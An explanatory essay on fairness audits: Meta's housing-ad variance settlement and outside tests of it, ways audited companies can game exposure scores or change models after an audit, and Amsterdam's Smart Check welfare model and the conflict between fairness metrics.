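eligible ratio = impressions of all ads shown to the group's eligible members in the past 30 days ÷ impressions of all ads shown to the whole eligible audience in that time

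delivery ratio = this ad's impressions shown to the group ÷ all of this ad's impressions

The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between them:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an ad whose eligible ratio is 0.5 for both men and women. If men receive 40% of its impressions and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1. Moving a tenth of the impressions from women to men would reduce the variance to zero.

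The eligible ratio is the split an ad would get if Meta placed it at random among the ads its audience sees, so it gives more weight to people who see more ads. If an audience consists of 100 men who each saw 200 ads last month and 100 women who each saw 300, the eligible ratio for women is 30,000 ÷ 50,000 = 0.6. An ad shown equally often to men and women would then have a variance of 0.1.

Meta engineers Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) defend the choice of benchmark in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that the eligible audience does not depend on Meta's ranking algorithms and that Meta's policies already limit discriminatory targeting. But the eligible audience does depend on the advertiser's targeting choices. If few Black people live in the area an advertiser targets, an ad that hardly any Black people see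 can have a variance of zero. Meta's *Special Ad Categories* rules reduce this risk by banning housing advertisers from targeting postcodes and requiring any location they choose in the US to cover at least a 15-mile radius.

The metric also covers only two of the seven characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects, and it treats them separately. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, objects that it leaves out disability and national origin and does not detect discrimination against people with a particular combination of characteristics. Suppose an audience has equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, all equally active. If Meta shows an ad only to Black men and white women, and equally often to each group, the variance is zero for both sex and race, even though no Black woman sees the ad.

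### The targets and how Meta met them

The parties agreed on limits of 5% and 10% for the variance. They called the share of housing ads within a limit "coverage" and set coverage targets that rose in three stages during 2023. *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc. f/k/a Facebook, Inc* (2023), a letter from the U.S. Department of Justice to the judge, lists the targets. *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by the outside reviewer, Guidehouse, gives the results for 2024.

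| Ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Target by April 2023 | Target by December 2023 | Result for May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex within 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex within 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Variance by race within 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Variance by race within 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

A second, slightly lower set of targets covers all housing ads with at least 300 impressions. Meta met those too. Ads with fewer than 300 impressions have no target.

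The system works by changing bids, as Timmaraju and colleagues and Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) explain:

1. Once enough people have seen an ad, Meta compares its audience so far with the benchmark.
2. At the next opportunity to show the ad, a piece of software called the controller receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of which groups have seen the ad too little. It does not receive the user's own sex or race.
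3. The controller decides whether to multiply the advertiser's bid, which makes the ad more likely to win the auction. It can also be set up to lower bids.
4. Meta measures the audience again, and the cycle continues throughout the campaign.

Meta trained the controller by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The reward rose by one point for each impression in an under-served group and fell by one point for each impression in an over-served group. A second view by the same person therefore counted as much as a view by someone new. The reward formula did not include the cost to the advertiser.

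Meta takes users' sex from their profiles but has to estimate their race. It combines surnames and postcodes with census data to calculate the probability that someone belongs to each racial group. Meta then adds random noise to the totals to protect users' privacy.

### What the paid reviewer could check

Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse as reviewer and paid for its work, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse had issued five reports by the end of 2024, according to the department's web page on the case.

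For every housing ad with at least 300 impressions, Meta gave Guidehouse the number of impressions for each group, the corresponding numbers for the eligible audience, and the variance it had calculated. Guidehouse recalculated the variance and coverage from these totals. In the fifth report, all eight of Guidehouse's coverage figures matched Meta's to a tenth of a percentage point.

That match shows that Meta applied the formula correctly to its own numbers. It is much weaker evidence that the numbers were right, since Guidehouse had no data on individual users and ran no test ads. Guidehouse also received no information on costs, so it could not have noticed if the system made housing ads more expensive.

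The reviewer, Guidehouse, did more than compute the two metrics, although Imana and colleagues write that it "simply computes" them. It also created artificial data to test Meta's methods for sampling users, estimating race and adding noise. It found that the results were sensitive to how confident Meta must be before it assigns someone to a racial group. Meta uses a threshold of 50%, which Guidehouse considered reasonable because it is common practice. Guidehouse also found that some samples of the eligible audience were too small and that the calculations left out some impressions, but even in the worst case, these problems would not have pushed Meta below its targets.

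The review's limits came partly from the settlement. Guidehouse could request any information necessary to verify compliance with the metrics, and a court could settle disputes over access. But the metrics did not include cost or the number of people reached, so Guidehouse had little basis for demanding that information. In his updates to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023), then Meta's vice president of civil rights, cited Guidehouse's reports as verification that the system met the agreed standards. That was accurate, but a reader could easily mistake it for a broader endorsement.

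### Counting views instead of people

Imana and colleagues identified three gaps in the settlement's terms. The first is that Meta measures variance using impressions, which include repeat views by the same person. Suppose men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, and Meta shows a housing ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. The variance is zero, even though 100 men and only one woman have seen the ad.

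Advertisers already get a separate figure for reach, the number of different accounts that saw an ad. Imana and colleagues recommend calculating the variance from reach. Repeated views have some value, because people may ignore an ad the first time, but a woman who never sees the ad cannot respond to it.

### Leaving out the largest campaigns

The coverage targets also count every ad equally, whether it has 1,500 impressions or a million. Meta may exceed the 10% limit for race on 19% of the larger ads, and the settlement does not restrict which ones. A company that wanted to do as little as possible could even out who sees its small campaigns and leave the biggest ones unchanged.

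To estimate how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues used Meta's public data on political ads, because comparable figures for housing ads were not available. A small number of campaigns accounted for most of the 1.3 billion impressions in their sample of almost 33,000 US ads from 2024.

| Ads exempted | Impressions exempted if Meta picks the largest ads | Impressions exempted if it picks at random |
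|---|---|---|
| 19% (the 10% limit for race) | 78.9% | 19% |
| 39% (the 5% limit for race) | 90.3% | 39% |

The study shows that the terms permit such selective application, but not that Meta does it. The U.S. Department of Justice said in *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, which announced the targets, that the system would operate on all housing ads. Guidehouse's figures are also weak evidence that Meta is not favouring small campaigns. Coverage for race at the 10% limit was 85.5% among ads with more than 1,000 impressions but 83.8% when smaller ads were included, so the smaller ads exceeded the limit more often. Meta says it has fewer opportunities to correct an ad that few people see.

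But a few enormous campaigns could all exceed the limit without noticeably changing the 85.5%. Imana and colleagues suggest setting separate targets for campaigns of different sizes and having the reviewer check how large the non-compliant ads are. It would also help to report the share of impressions that belonged to compliant ads, which Guidehouse already had the numbers to calculate. Computer scientists have studied more generally what a metric can guarantee when a company responds to it strategically.

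### Levelling down

Meta could also reduce the variance by showing an ad to fewer people. This is levelling down, in which a gap between groups closes because the better-off group loses and the other gains nothing. Suppose an ad's eligible ratio is 0.5 for each sex, and everyone who sees the ad sees it once:

| | Women who see the ad | Men who see the ad | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 600 | 400 | 0.1 |
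| Show it to fewer women | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Show it to fewer women and more men | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Show it to more men | 600 | 600 | 0 |

The last three outcomes count as equally good under the settlement, although the first of the three helps no men and deprives 200 women of the ad.

Philosophers have long used cases like this to argue against valuing equality for its own sake. Derek Parfit named this the "levelling down objection" in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be an improvement in at least one respect, even when it harms some people and benefits nobody. Parfit's example was blinding everyone who can see, so that they are no better off than the blind. Many people find it absurd to call this better in any way. Parfit described an alternative, the priority view, on which benefits matter more the worse off the recipients are,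 so showing the ad to 400 women instead of 600 is only a loss.

Some egalitarians accept the conclusion but don't think it undermines their view. Larry Temkin, for example, argues that equality is one value among several, so levelling down can be better in one respect but much worse overall. Others object to inequality mainly because of how it arises. If a company steers housing ads away from Black users because of their race, it wrongs them even if they see no fewer ads than they otherwise would.

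Levelling down may also help someone when the thing on offer is scarce. Only one household can rent a flat, so if 200 fewer women see the ad, the same 400 men have a better chance of getting it. This defence does not work for mortgages or home insurance, whose ads the settlement also counts as housing ads, because a company can sell them to almost anyone who qualifies.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell applied the objection to machine learning in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), arguing that developers often equalise a fairness metric by making their system perform worse for some groups. Imana and colleagues cite simulations in which fairness rules for online ads had this effect unless they also kept total impressions from falling. They want future settlements to address the risk explicitly. Meta could meet a minimum number of impressions by showing the ad to the same people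 more often, so a minimum number of people reached in each group would protect users better.

### Running the same ad twice

To find out what the system does in practice, Imana and colleagues bought pairs of identical ads and turned the system on for only one ad in each pair. Advertisers must tell Meta when an ad is for housing, and Meta's public statements imply that this label activates the system. Leaving the label off a real housing ad would have broken Meta's rules, so the researchers used ads that weren't for housing and falsely labelled one copy in each pair as housing. They thought this posed no risk to users because it only made delivery stricter.

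They chose six ads whose audiences they expected to be skewed: a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions on average. Each audience had 30,000 people from North Carolina's public voter records, split equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see their ads, so the researchers filled each audience with Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others, and inferred race from location. They tested each ad for sex and for race on three audiences, which made 36 pairs.

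Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the system, so there was less to correct.

The researchers did not know the exact benchmark Meta used, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads that had the system on. This is somewhat circular, because those ads will tend to be close to their own average. But the estimate, 42% Black and 58% white, was within a percentage point of the racial split among the uploaded voters whom Meta could match to accounts. The change is also visible without any benchmark, since the hair ad's audience was 60–65% Black without the system and 43–44% with it.

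But turning the system on also reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.82% on average and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12.02%. These findings largely overlap, because an ad with a fixed budget costs more per person when it reaches fewer people. For example, if a $20 ad reaches 902 people instead of 1,000, the cost per thousand rises from $20 to about $22.

A likely reason is that the system has to outbid more competitors to show an ad to people Meta's software rates as unlikely to click. Imana and colleagues also found levelling down in the hair ad's results. In four of the ad's six pairs, both groups saw less of it when the system was on. In another pair, one group's exposure fell substantially without a corresponding rise in the other's.

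These experiments have several limits:

- Each copy needed its own audience, so that the two would not bid against each other. Competition from other advertisers may have differed between the audiences.
- The test measures the effect of the housing label, so it would also pick up anything else Meta does differently for ads with that label.
- All the ads had small budgets, and none of them was for housing. The results do not show how Meta treats large campaigns or how much more a typical landlord pays.

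The researchers also corrected an error in the original paper's figures for men and say the error does not affect their conclusions. Timmaraju and colleagues report that the fairness metric improved significantly in Meta's own live tests, which agrees with the outside results on variance. That metric can improve even when reach falls.

### Job and credit ads

In October 2023, Meta voluntarily extended the system to US ads for jobs and credit. Imana and colleagues tested the extension by running the hair ad with each label on three audiences. With a job or credit label, 55–60% of the people who saw the ad were Black. That was closer to the result without the system than to the 43–44% with the housing label, and the variance stayed above 10%.

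This result comes from only one ad, but the difference between labels was consistent. The settlement's targets apply only to housing, so Meta may be using looser limits for other ads. Imana and colleagues recommend that Meta publish its limits for job and credit ads, because without them nobody can tell whether the system is falling short or working as Meta intended.

### Splitting the budget instead

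Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They divided a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, aimed separately at Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system. Across 36 comparisons, the split campaigns nearly always reached more people in each group and cost less per person.

The researchers conclude that the higher costs result from Meta's design and are not inherent to fairer delivery. Their experiment supports this for reach. But they acknowledge that equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, and their published comparison covers reach and cost but not variance. It therefore does not establish that split campaigns would meet the settlement's targets.

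The method would also be hard to adopt. Meta does not let housing advertisers target people by sex or race, and most advertisers do not know the race of their audience. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split budgets for advertisers, using its existing estimates of users' race. But Meta uses those estimates only to measure whole audiences, and deliberately keeps individuals' estimated race from the system that adjusts bids. To split a budget, Meta would have to sort individual users by estimated race before deciding which campaign could reach them. Some users would object, and the government's original complaint was partly that Meta used information related to race to decide who saw housing ads.

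### After June 2026

The settlement's term ended on 27 June 2026, four years after the court approved it. The docket on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* page shows no filings between January 2023 and November 2025, so the end date had not changed by then. Meta no longer has to run the system, meet the targets or pay for a reviewer under the settlement. The government's promise not to sue Meta over related claims ended with the term too, but a new case seems unlikely while federal agencies are retreating from disparate-impact enforcement.

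It is unclear whether Meta still uses the system. Its help pages still listed housing as a special category in September 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies. But Meta introduced that category in 2019, before the system existed, so selecting it may no longer activate the system. An outsider could find out without Meta's cooperation by repeating the paired test, which costs $40 a pair.

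## What a metric can certify when the audited company responds to it

Meta knew how the settlement would measure its ads and could choose how to meet the targets. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, study a similar problem in online safety. A regulator publishes a score for how much harmful content a platform recommends to children, and the platform then decides what to show. They ask when a good score guarantees that children see little harmful content, whatever the platform does. They propose a different way of scoring content and prove a limit on how much harmful exposure can remain, but they have not tested the method on a real platform.

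### Exposure scores as evidence of compliance

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, platforms must keep pornography and material on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders away from under-18s altogether. The regulator, Ofcom (2026), explains that they also must not push other harmful content, such as violent videos and dangerous challenges, in children's feeds. Ofcom's codes of practice list measures that platforms can take. According to the UK government, a platform that follows all the relevant measures in a code counts as complying with the corresponding duties, so it matters what evidence the codes accept.

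In June 2025, Ofcom proposed that platforms collect safety metrics when they test their recommender systems, the software that chooses what each user sees. Ofcom's *Statement* (2025), updated with its final decisions in November 2026, recommends that certain platforms remove illegal content from children's recommended feeds. Ofcom did not say in that announcement whether it had kept the metrics proposal. The new measures still have to go through Parliament.

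In 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act. Burnat and Davidson see these guidelines and a UK proposal as part of a trend towards treating scores as evidence of compliance. They also assume that the regulator sets a pass mark, which goes further than the UK proposal they describe.

### How a score can improve while exposure stays the same

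A platform can often show the same content in several versions, or variants. A video may have different captions or thumbnails, and several posts may express the same idea in different words. In Burnat and Davidson's model, an automated detector gives each variant a score m between 0 and 1, with higher scores for content that looks more harmful. The auditor groups variants with the same meaning into a class. If x is a variant's share of all recommendations, and h is 1 for harmful variants and 0 for harmless ones, then:

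true exposure H = Σ (x × h)

measured score M = Σ (x × m)

The platform passes if M is no higher than a published budget.

Suppose a harmful video scores 0.90 with one caption and 0.10 with another, and the budget is 0.20. The platform uses the first version for a fifth of its recommendations and harmless videos that score 0.05 for the rest. Its measured score is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22, so it fails. If it switches to the second caption, the score drops to 0.06 and it passes, although a fifth of its recommendations are still harmful. It could even recommend only the second version and pass with a score of 0.10.

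This is an example of Goodhart's law. It could happen automatically, because software that searches for the most engaging feed with a passing score would tend to favour low-scoring versions of harmful content. Burnat and Davidson cite HateCheck, a public set of 3,728 test cases, as evidence that small changes in wording or spelling can change how real moderation software reacts.

A metric is called "manipulation invariant" if it depends only on how much of each class a platform shows, and not on which variants the platform picks. A metric that gives two variants in the same class different scores can't have this property, because swapping one for the other changes the metric's value but not the amount of each class shown.

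### Giving every variant the highest score in its class

Burnat and Davidson's solution is to give each variant the highest score that any variant in its class receives. Both versions of the video would then score 0.90, and changing the caption would not help the platform.

The new scores also make it possible to calculate a limit on harmful exposure:

1. Let α be the lowest score of any harmful class, so that every harmful variant now scores at least α.
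2. If harmful content makes up a share H of recommendations, it adds at least α × H to the measured score.
3. Harmless content cannot add less than zero, so M ≥ α × H.
4. Dividing by α gives H ≤ M ÷ α. For a platform that passes, H is at most the budget divided by α.

The table applies this to an invented catalogue of four harmless items and three harmful classes, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring variant. The last column shows what a platform would do if it maximised an invented measure of engagement within a budget of 0.20.

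| Score given to each variant | Lowest score of a harmful variant | Guaranteed limit on H | H chosen by the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 0.10 | 0.20 ÷ 0.10 = 2.0 | 1.00 |
| The average in its class | 0.475 | 0.20 ÷ 0.475 = 0.421 | 0.146 |
| The highest in its class | 0.85 | 0.20 ÷ 0.85 = 0.235 | 0.074 |

A limit of 2.0, or 200%, is useless because harmful content can't make up more than 100% of the recommendations. Using the highest score in each class gives a limit of 23.5%. In this example, a platform that tried to show as much harmful content as possible could reach only about 19%, because the harmless items also have scores above zero.

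Averaging the scores of all variants in a class also makes the metric manipulation-invariant, but it lowers the scores of some variants that the detector had recognised as harmful. Burnat and Davidson prove that taking the highest score is the smallest change that treats all variants in a class alike without lowering any score. Taking the highest score reduces the platform's engagement from 0.82 to 0.67 on their invented scale.

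### What the limit depends on

The detector must recognise at least one variant of every kind of harmful content. If the highest score in one harmful class is only 0.05, the limit becomes 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4, which again rules nothing out. Burnat and Davidson recommend excluding such a class from the overall guarantee and reporting it as uncertified until the detector improves.

The limit also depends on how the auditor decides that two variants mean the same thing. In a smaller example, raising the required confidence from 0.70 to 0.90 split one harmful class in two. This left the low-scoring variant in a class by itself, so α fell from 0.85 to 0.10. If the required confidence is too low, however, harmful and harmless items can end up in the same class, and its label will be wrong for some of them.

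To allow for wrong labels, Burnat and Davidson add an error term, η:

H ≤ M ÷ α + η

With a budget of 0.20, an α of 0.90 and an η of 0.18, the limit rises from 0.22 to 0.40. The paper warns that auditors cannot take η from an average error rate, because a platform might concentrate its recommendations on the few items with wrong labels, and suggests using the highest probability of error for any single variant instead.

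Even this is not a firm guarantee if the platform knows which labels are wrong. If one harmful item is labelled harmless, the platform could recommend only that item, and H would be 1. An 18% chance of error per item limits the expected harm only if the platform chooses items independently of the errors. A guarantee against every response requires a correct label for every item the platform might show. Burnat and Davidson propose having at least three people check each variant, which would take about an hour of work for a class of 20. That is manageable for one class but would be expensive for a large platform.

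They also assume that the platform cannot add new kinds of variants after the auditor publishes the rules, and that the auditor knows exactly what the platform recommended. A better formula cannot stop a company from altering the data it submits.

H also has the same weakness as impressions in the ad settlement, because it counts recommendations, not children. If H is 10%, one child in ten might see nothing but harmful content.

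All the tests were synthetic. In a small example, Burnat and Davidson checked 53,130 possible mixes of content and found none that exceeded the limit. In 500 randomly generated catalogues, a platform maximising engagement showed only harmful content under the original scoring, but an average of 11.6% harmful content under the new scoring. In a test using classes based on HateCheck and invented detector scores, the new scoring reduced harmful exposure from 47% to 17%. The limit follows from the algebra, so the tests add little support for it. They also cannot show how high α would be on a real platform, which determines whether the limit is low enough to be useful.

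### Fairness audits that hold after the model changes

A company can also respond to an audit by changing its model afterwards. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies this problem for demographic parity, the difference between two groups' selection rates. The auditor submits cases to the model and sees which ones it selects. The company may later switch to a more profitable model, but the new model must give the same answers on the cases the auditor checked, since the auditor could submit them again.

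Yan and Zhang call an audit "manipulation-proof" if its estimate stays within a chosen margin of error for every model the company could switch to without changing the answers the auditor has already seen. An accurate estimate may not meet this standard. Suppose a lender has 200 applicants from one group, and an auditor checks a random 100 and finds that the model approves 40. The estimate of 40% is probably close to the truth. But the company could switch to a model that gives the same answers for those 100 and rejects everyone else, making the approval rate 20%, or approves everyone else, making it 70%.

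An auditor can learn more from each question if it knows what kind of model the company uses. If a lender approves everyone above some income, and the auditor finds that it rejects applicants with £29,000 and approves those with £30,000, only decisions for incomes between those two remain uncertain. Yan and Zhang describe the best possible way to choose questions one at a time, but it takes too much computation to be practical. They also give a faster method that needs somewhat more questions.

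This advantage disappears for very flexible models. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that if a model can fit any pattern of answers, no way of choosing cases is better than random sampling. Each answer then reveals nothing about the applicants the auditor did not check. The range of gaps that remain possible is:

2 − (share of group A checked + share of group B checked)

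Before an audit, demographic parity can be anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2. Checking a tenth of each group narrows that range only to 1.8.

Godinot and colleagues also tested four types of model on three datasets, checking 10% of the cases each time. Simple linear models left little room for change on the two larger datasets. The most flexible models had a range close to 2 on two of the three datasets. This is a practical problem for auditors because companies often use flexible models, which predict well.

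### How much unfairness a limited audit leaves possible

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a company with an unrestricted choice of models could widen a gap after an audit. Suppose a model selects 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 500 of 1,000 from group B, a gap of 10 percentage points. To widen the gap as much as possible, the company would select the 400 it had rejected from group A and reject the 500 it had selected from group B. Let N be the number of these applicants, here 900. If the auditor can check B applicants in total, then:

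possible increase in the gap ≥ (N − B) ÷ size of the larger group

Each check prevents at most one of the 900 changes. Even if the auditor checks 100 people and all of them are among the 900, the gap could still grow by (900 − 100) ÷ 1,000 = 80 points, to 90. A random sample of 100 would include only about 45 of the 900 and so prevent fewer changes.

An auditor who does concentrate on the 900 gets a misleading picture of the current model, because the sample contains only rejected applicants from group A and selected ones from group B. Verma and colleagues therefore also consider audits in which the gap among the people checked must be within a tolerance, α, of the model's actual gap. (This α has nothing to do with the one in Burnat and Davidson's limit.) The auditor then has to spend some checks on people whose results the company had no reason to change. The formula is simplest when the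 two groups have the same size, s, and the auditor checks equal numbers from each:

possible increase in the gap ≥ [N − (B ÷ 2) × (1 + current gap + α)] ÷ s

| Applicants checked, out of 2,000 | Gap still possible if the auditor checks only the 900 | Gap still possible with a balanced sample and a 5-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 points | 94 points |
| 500 | 50 points | 71 points |
| 900 | 10 points | 48 points |

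A looser tolerance helps the auditor prevent changes but makes the reported gap less accurate. With 500 checks, raising the tolerance from 5 points to 20 lowers the possible gap from 71 points to about 68.

Group sizes matter because one person's result affects the selection rate of a small group more. Suppose the selection rates are still 60% and 50%, but group A has 1,800 applicants and group B has 200. Changing one result moves group B's rate by half a point and group A's by about 0.06 points, so the auditor should check group B first. With 50 checks, the first formula gives a possible increase in the gap of at least 43 points. A full calculation gives 65, so the formula can badly understate the risk when the groups are unequal.

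The figures also cover only changes that widen the existing gap. In the equal-sized example, an auditor who checked all 900 people would prevent any such change. But the company could still reverse the gap to favour group B by changing the results of the 1,100 people the auditor did not check.

These are worst cases, and an ordinary model can change much less. When Verma and colleagues tested a small neural network and logistic regression, a simple statistical model, the gaps grew less than the formulas allow. On the COMPAS data, the logistic regression model could change very little once the auditor had checked about 50 people. An auditor who knows that a company will keep using a simple model can therefore guarantee far more than one who knows nothing about the model.

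### Repeat audits, records and independent samples

A second audit would easily detect the worst cases in the table. If the gap had grown from 10 points to 90, a new random sample of 50 people from each group would reveal it. Smaller changes require larger samples. With selection rates of 50% to 60%, measuring the gap to within 5 points takes about 750 people per group, and halving that margin of error takes four times as many. The auditor also has to use new cases that the company cannot predict, because the company can keep its answers to the old ones unchanged. Even then, the model might change again the next day. Verma and colleagues leave repeat audits and continuous monitoring to future research, so their formulas cannot be used to calculate how often an auditor would need to return.

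Access to records of a company's actual decisions would solve part of this problem, because auditors would no longer have to assume that the model in use is the one they tested. But those records contain personal data. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other health coverage, with different levels of access to data. They found that removing or anonymising information about individuals can make estimates of group differences much less reliable. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to anonymise or pseudonymise the personal data they share with researchers unless this would make the research impossible, so auditors may have to argue for better data case by case.

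Totals carry less risk to privacy, and they are enough for some metrics. An auditor can calculate Burnat and Davidson's revised score from just the number of recommendations in each class, without any child's viewing history. But somebody would still have to compare the totals with the underlying records.

Companies also worry that an auditor who asks enough questions could reconstruct their model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes asking the company to compare people from different groups, which can reveal where a model is biased without exposing the whole model. The method can tolerate some false answers, as long as each answer is more likely to be true than false. The paper still finds a trade-off between keeping a model confidential and auditing it reliably.

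A regulator can also collect evidence without going through the company. In May 2026, Ofcom (2026) increased its scrutiny of TikTok and YouTube because they had not set out how they would make their recommended feeds safe for children. LBC reported that the companies said the feeds were already safe. But in late 2025, about seven in ten children aged 11 to 17 told an Ofcom survey that they had experienced harmful content online, roughly the same share as before the child-safety duties took effect that July.

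The survey does not depend on a platform's labels or records, but it is too imprecise to replace them. A child who saw ten harmful videos each week before July and one each week afterwards could give the same answer both times, and the overall figure does not distinguish between platforms. Ofcom could use test accounts to measure a single platform's feed, although the platform might recommend different content to them than to real children.

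## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare check

Amsterdam built Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted the model to treat people fairly, so it had little reason to game its own audit. Officials chose a fairness metric with the harm to applicants in mind and retrained the model when that metric showed a bias. The retrained model did well in tests, but in a live pilot in 2023 it was biased in the opposite direction, and the city gave up the project.

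Amsterdam's officials knew how a welfare algorithm could go wrong. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the Dutch government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

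Few authorities have checked their systems as thoroughly as Amsterdam did. Rotterdam said it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that independent evaluations of such systems in use are comparatively rare.

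### How Smart Check worked

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and can send a suspicious one to investigators. The investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit their home unannounced. They find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases, and payments may be late during the investigation.

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to run fewer investigations, find real problems in a higher share of them, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 people spared from debt collection.

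The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up contributions from an applicant's characteristics so staff can see what raised the score. It used 15 characteristics, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins such as postcodes. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

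When an application was flagged, one enforcement officer would check whether it merited investigation, a second would investigate, and an official from another department would decide the application, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled as "investigation-worthy" or not. The city admitted that these labels were open to subjective interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs an AI laboratory that the city consulted, warned that a model trained on past decisions would inherit past biases. If caseworkers had wrongly found fault with one ethnic group more often, the model would learn to associate that group with more errors.

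More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the city's beneficiaries. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) explains that authorities know the outcome only for people they have checked, so they cannot reliably estimate error rates for everyone else without further assumptions. Checking a random sample would help, but some of the 14 data professionals Weerts interviewed said that inspectors see little point in examining cases that are almost certainly fine.

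### Choosing which mistakes to equalise

The city decided to equalise the false positive share, which is the proportion of everyone in a group who are wrongly flagged. This reflects the principle that the burden of needless investigations should fall evenly on different groups. Officials rejected the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, because they thought it measured the efficiency of the predictions and not the overall effect on vulnerable people.

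*The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the City of Amsterdam's general guide for developers, recommends looking at false positives when a model's intervention harms people, and at false negatives when it helps them. It also mentions that an auditor can calculate the false positive share from just the number of wrong flags and the size of the group, without knowing how many of the unflagged applications contained errors.

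Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained enough data to compare this metric with others. European data protection law barred the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent it their code and the city returned totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the arrangement as the first of its kind, to the newsroom's knowledge. The journalists had to trust the city's numbers, though these largely matched its unpublished internal reports. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

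For the original model, the figures were:

| Metric | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Which group fared worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch, by 53% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch, by 29% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch, by 70% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch, by 19% |

Among people whose applications were in order, the model was 70% more likely to flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. On the city's chosen metric, the gap was 29%. But the model's flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants.

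### Why the metrics disagree

The metrics disagree partly because the two groups had different base rates. The base rate, p, is the share of a group whose applications merited investigation. Let t be the true positive rate, meaning the share of those applications that the model flagged, and let d be the false discovery rate. The false positive rate, f, follows in three steps:

1. Correct flags make up p × t of the group.
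2. For every correct flag there are d ÷ (1 − d) wrong ones, so wrong flags make up p × t × d ÷ (1 − d) of the group. This is the false positive share.
3. Dividing by the share of the group whose applications were in order, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

f = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [d ÷ (1 − d)] × t

The published figures are enough to work out p and t. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives 1 − p, and subtracting the false positive share from the share flagged gives p × t.

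| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, p | 47.0% | 59.7% |
| True positive rate, t | 44.4% | 59.2% |
| p ÷ (1 − p) | 0.888 | 1.482 |
| d ÷ (1 − d) | 0.656 | 0.500 |
| False positive rate, f | 0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444 = 25.9% | 1.482 × 0.500 × 0.592 = 43.9% |

Both results match the published rates, so the figures are consistent with each other. This does not independently verify the data, because p and t come from the same figures.

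The same equation explains the dispute over COMPAS, in which ProPublica objected to unequal false positive rates and Northpointe pointed to roughly equal false discovery rates. If a medium or high score counts as a flag, the false positive rate in ProPublica's data was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. The base rates differed, at 51% and 39%.

In 2016, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used this equation to prove that the two sides' demands conflict. If two groups have different base rates, and a tool flags some people correctly and some wrongly in each group, its false discovery rate, false positive rate and true positive rate cannot all be the same for both groups. If d and t are the same, f must differ because p does.

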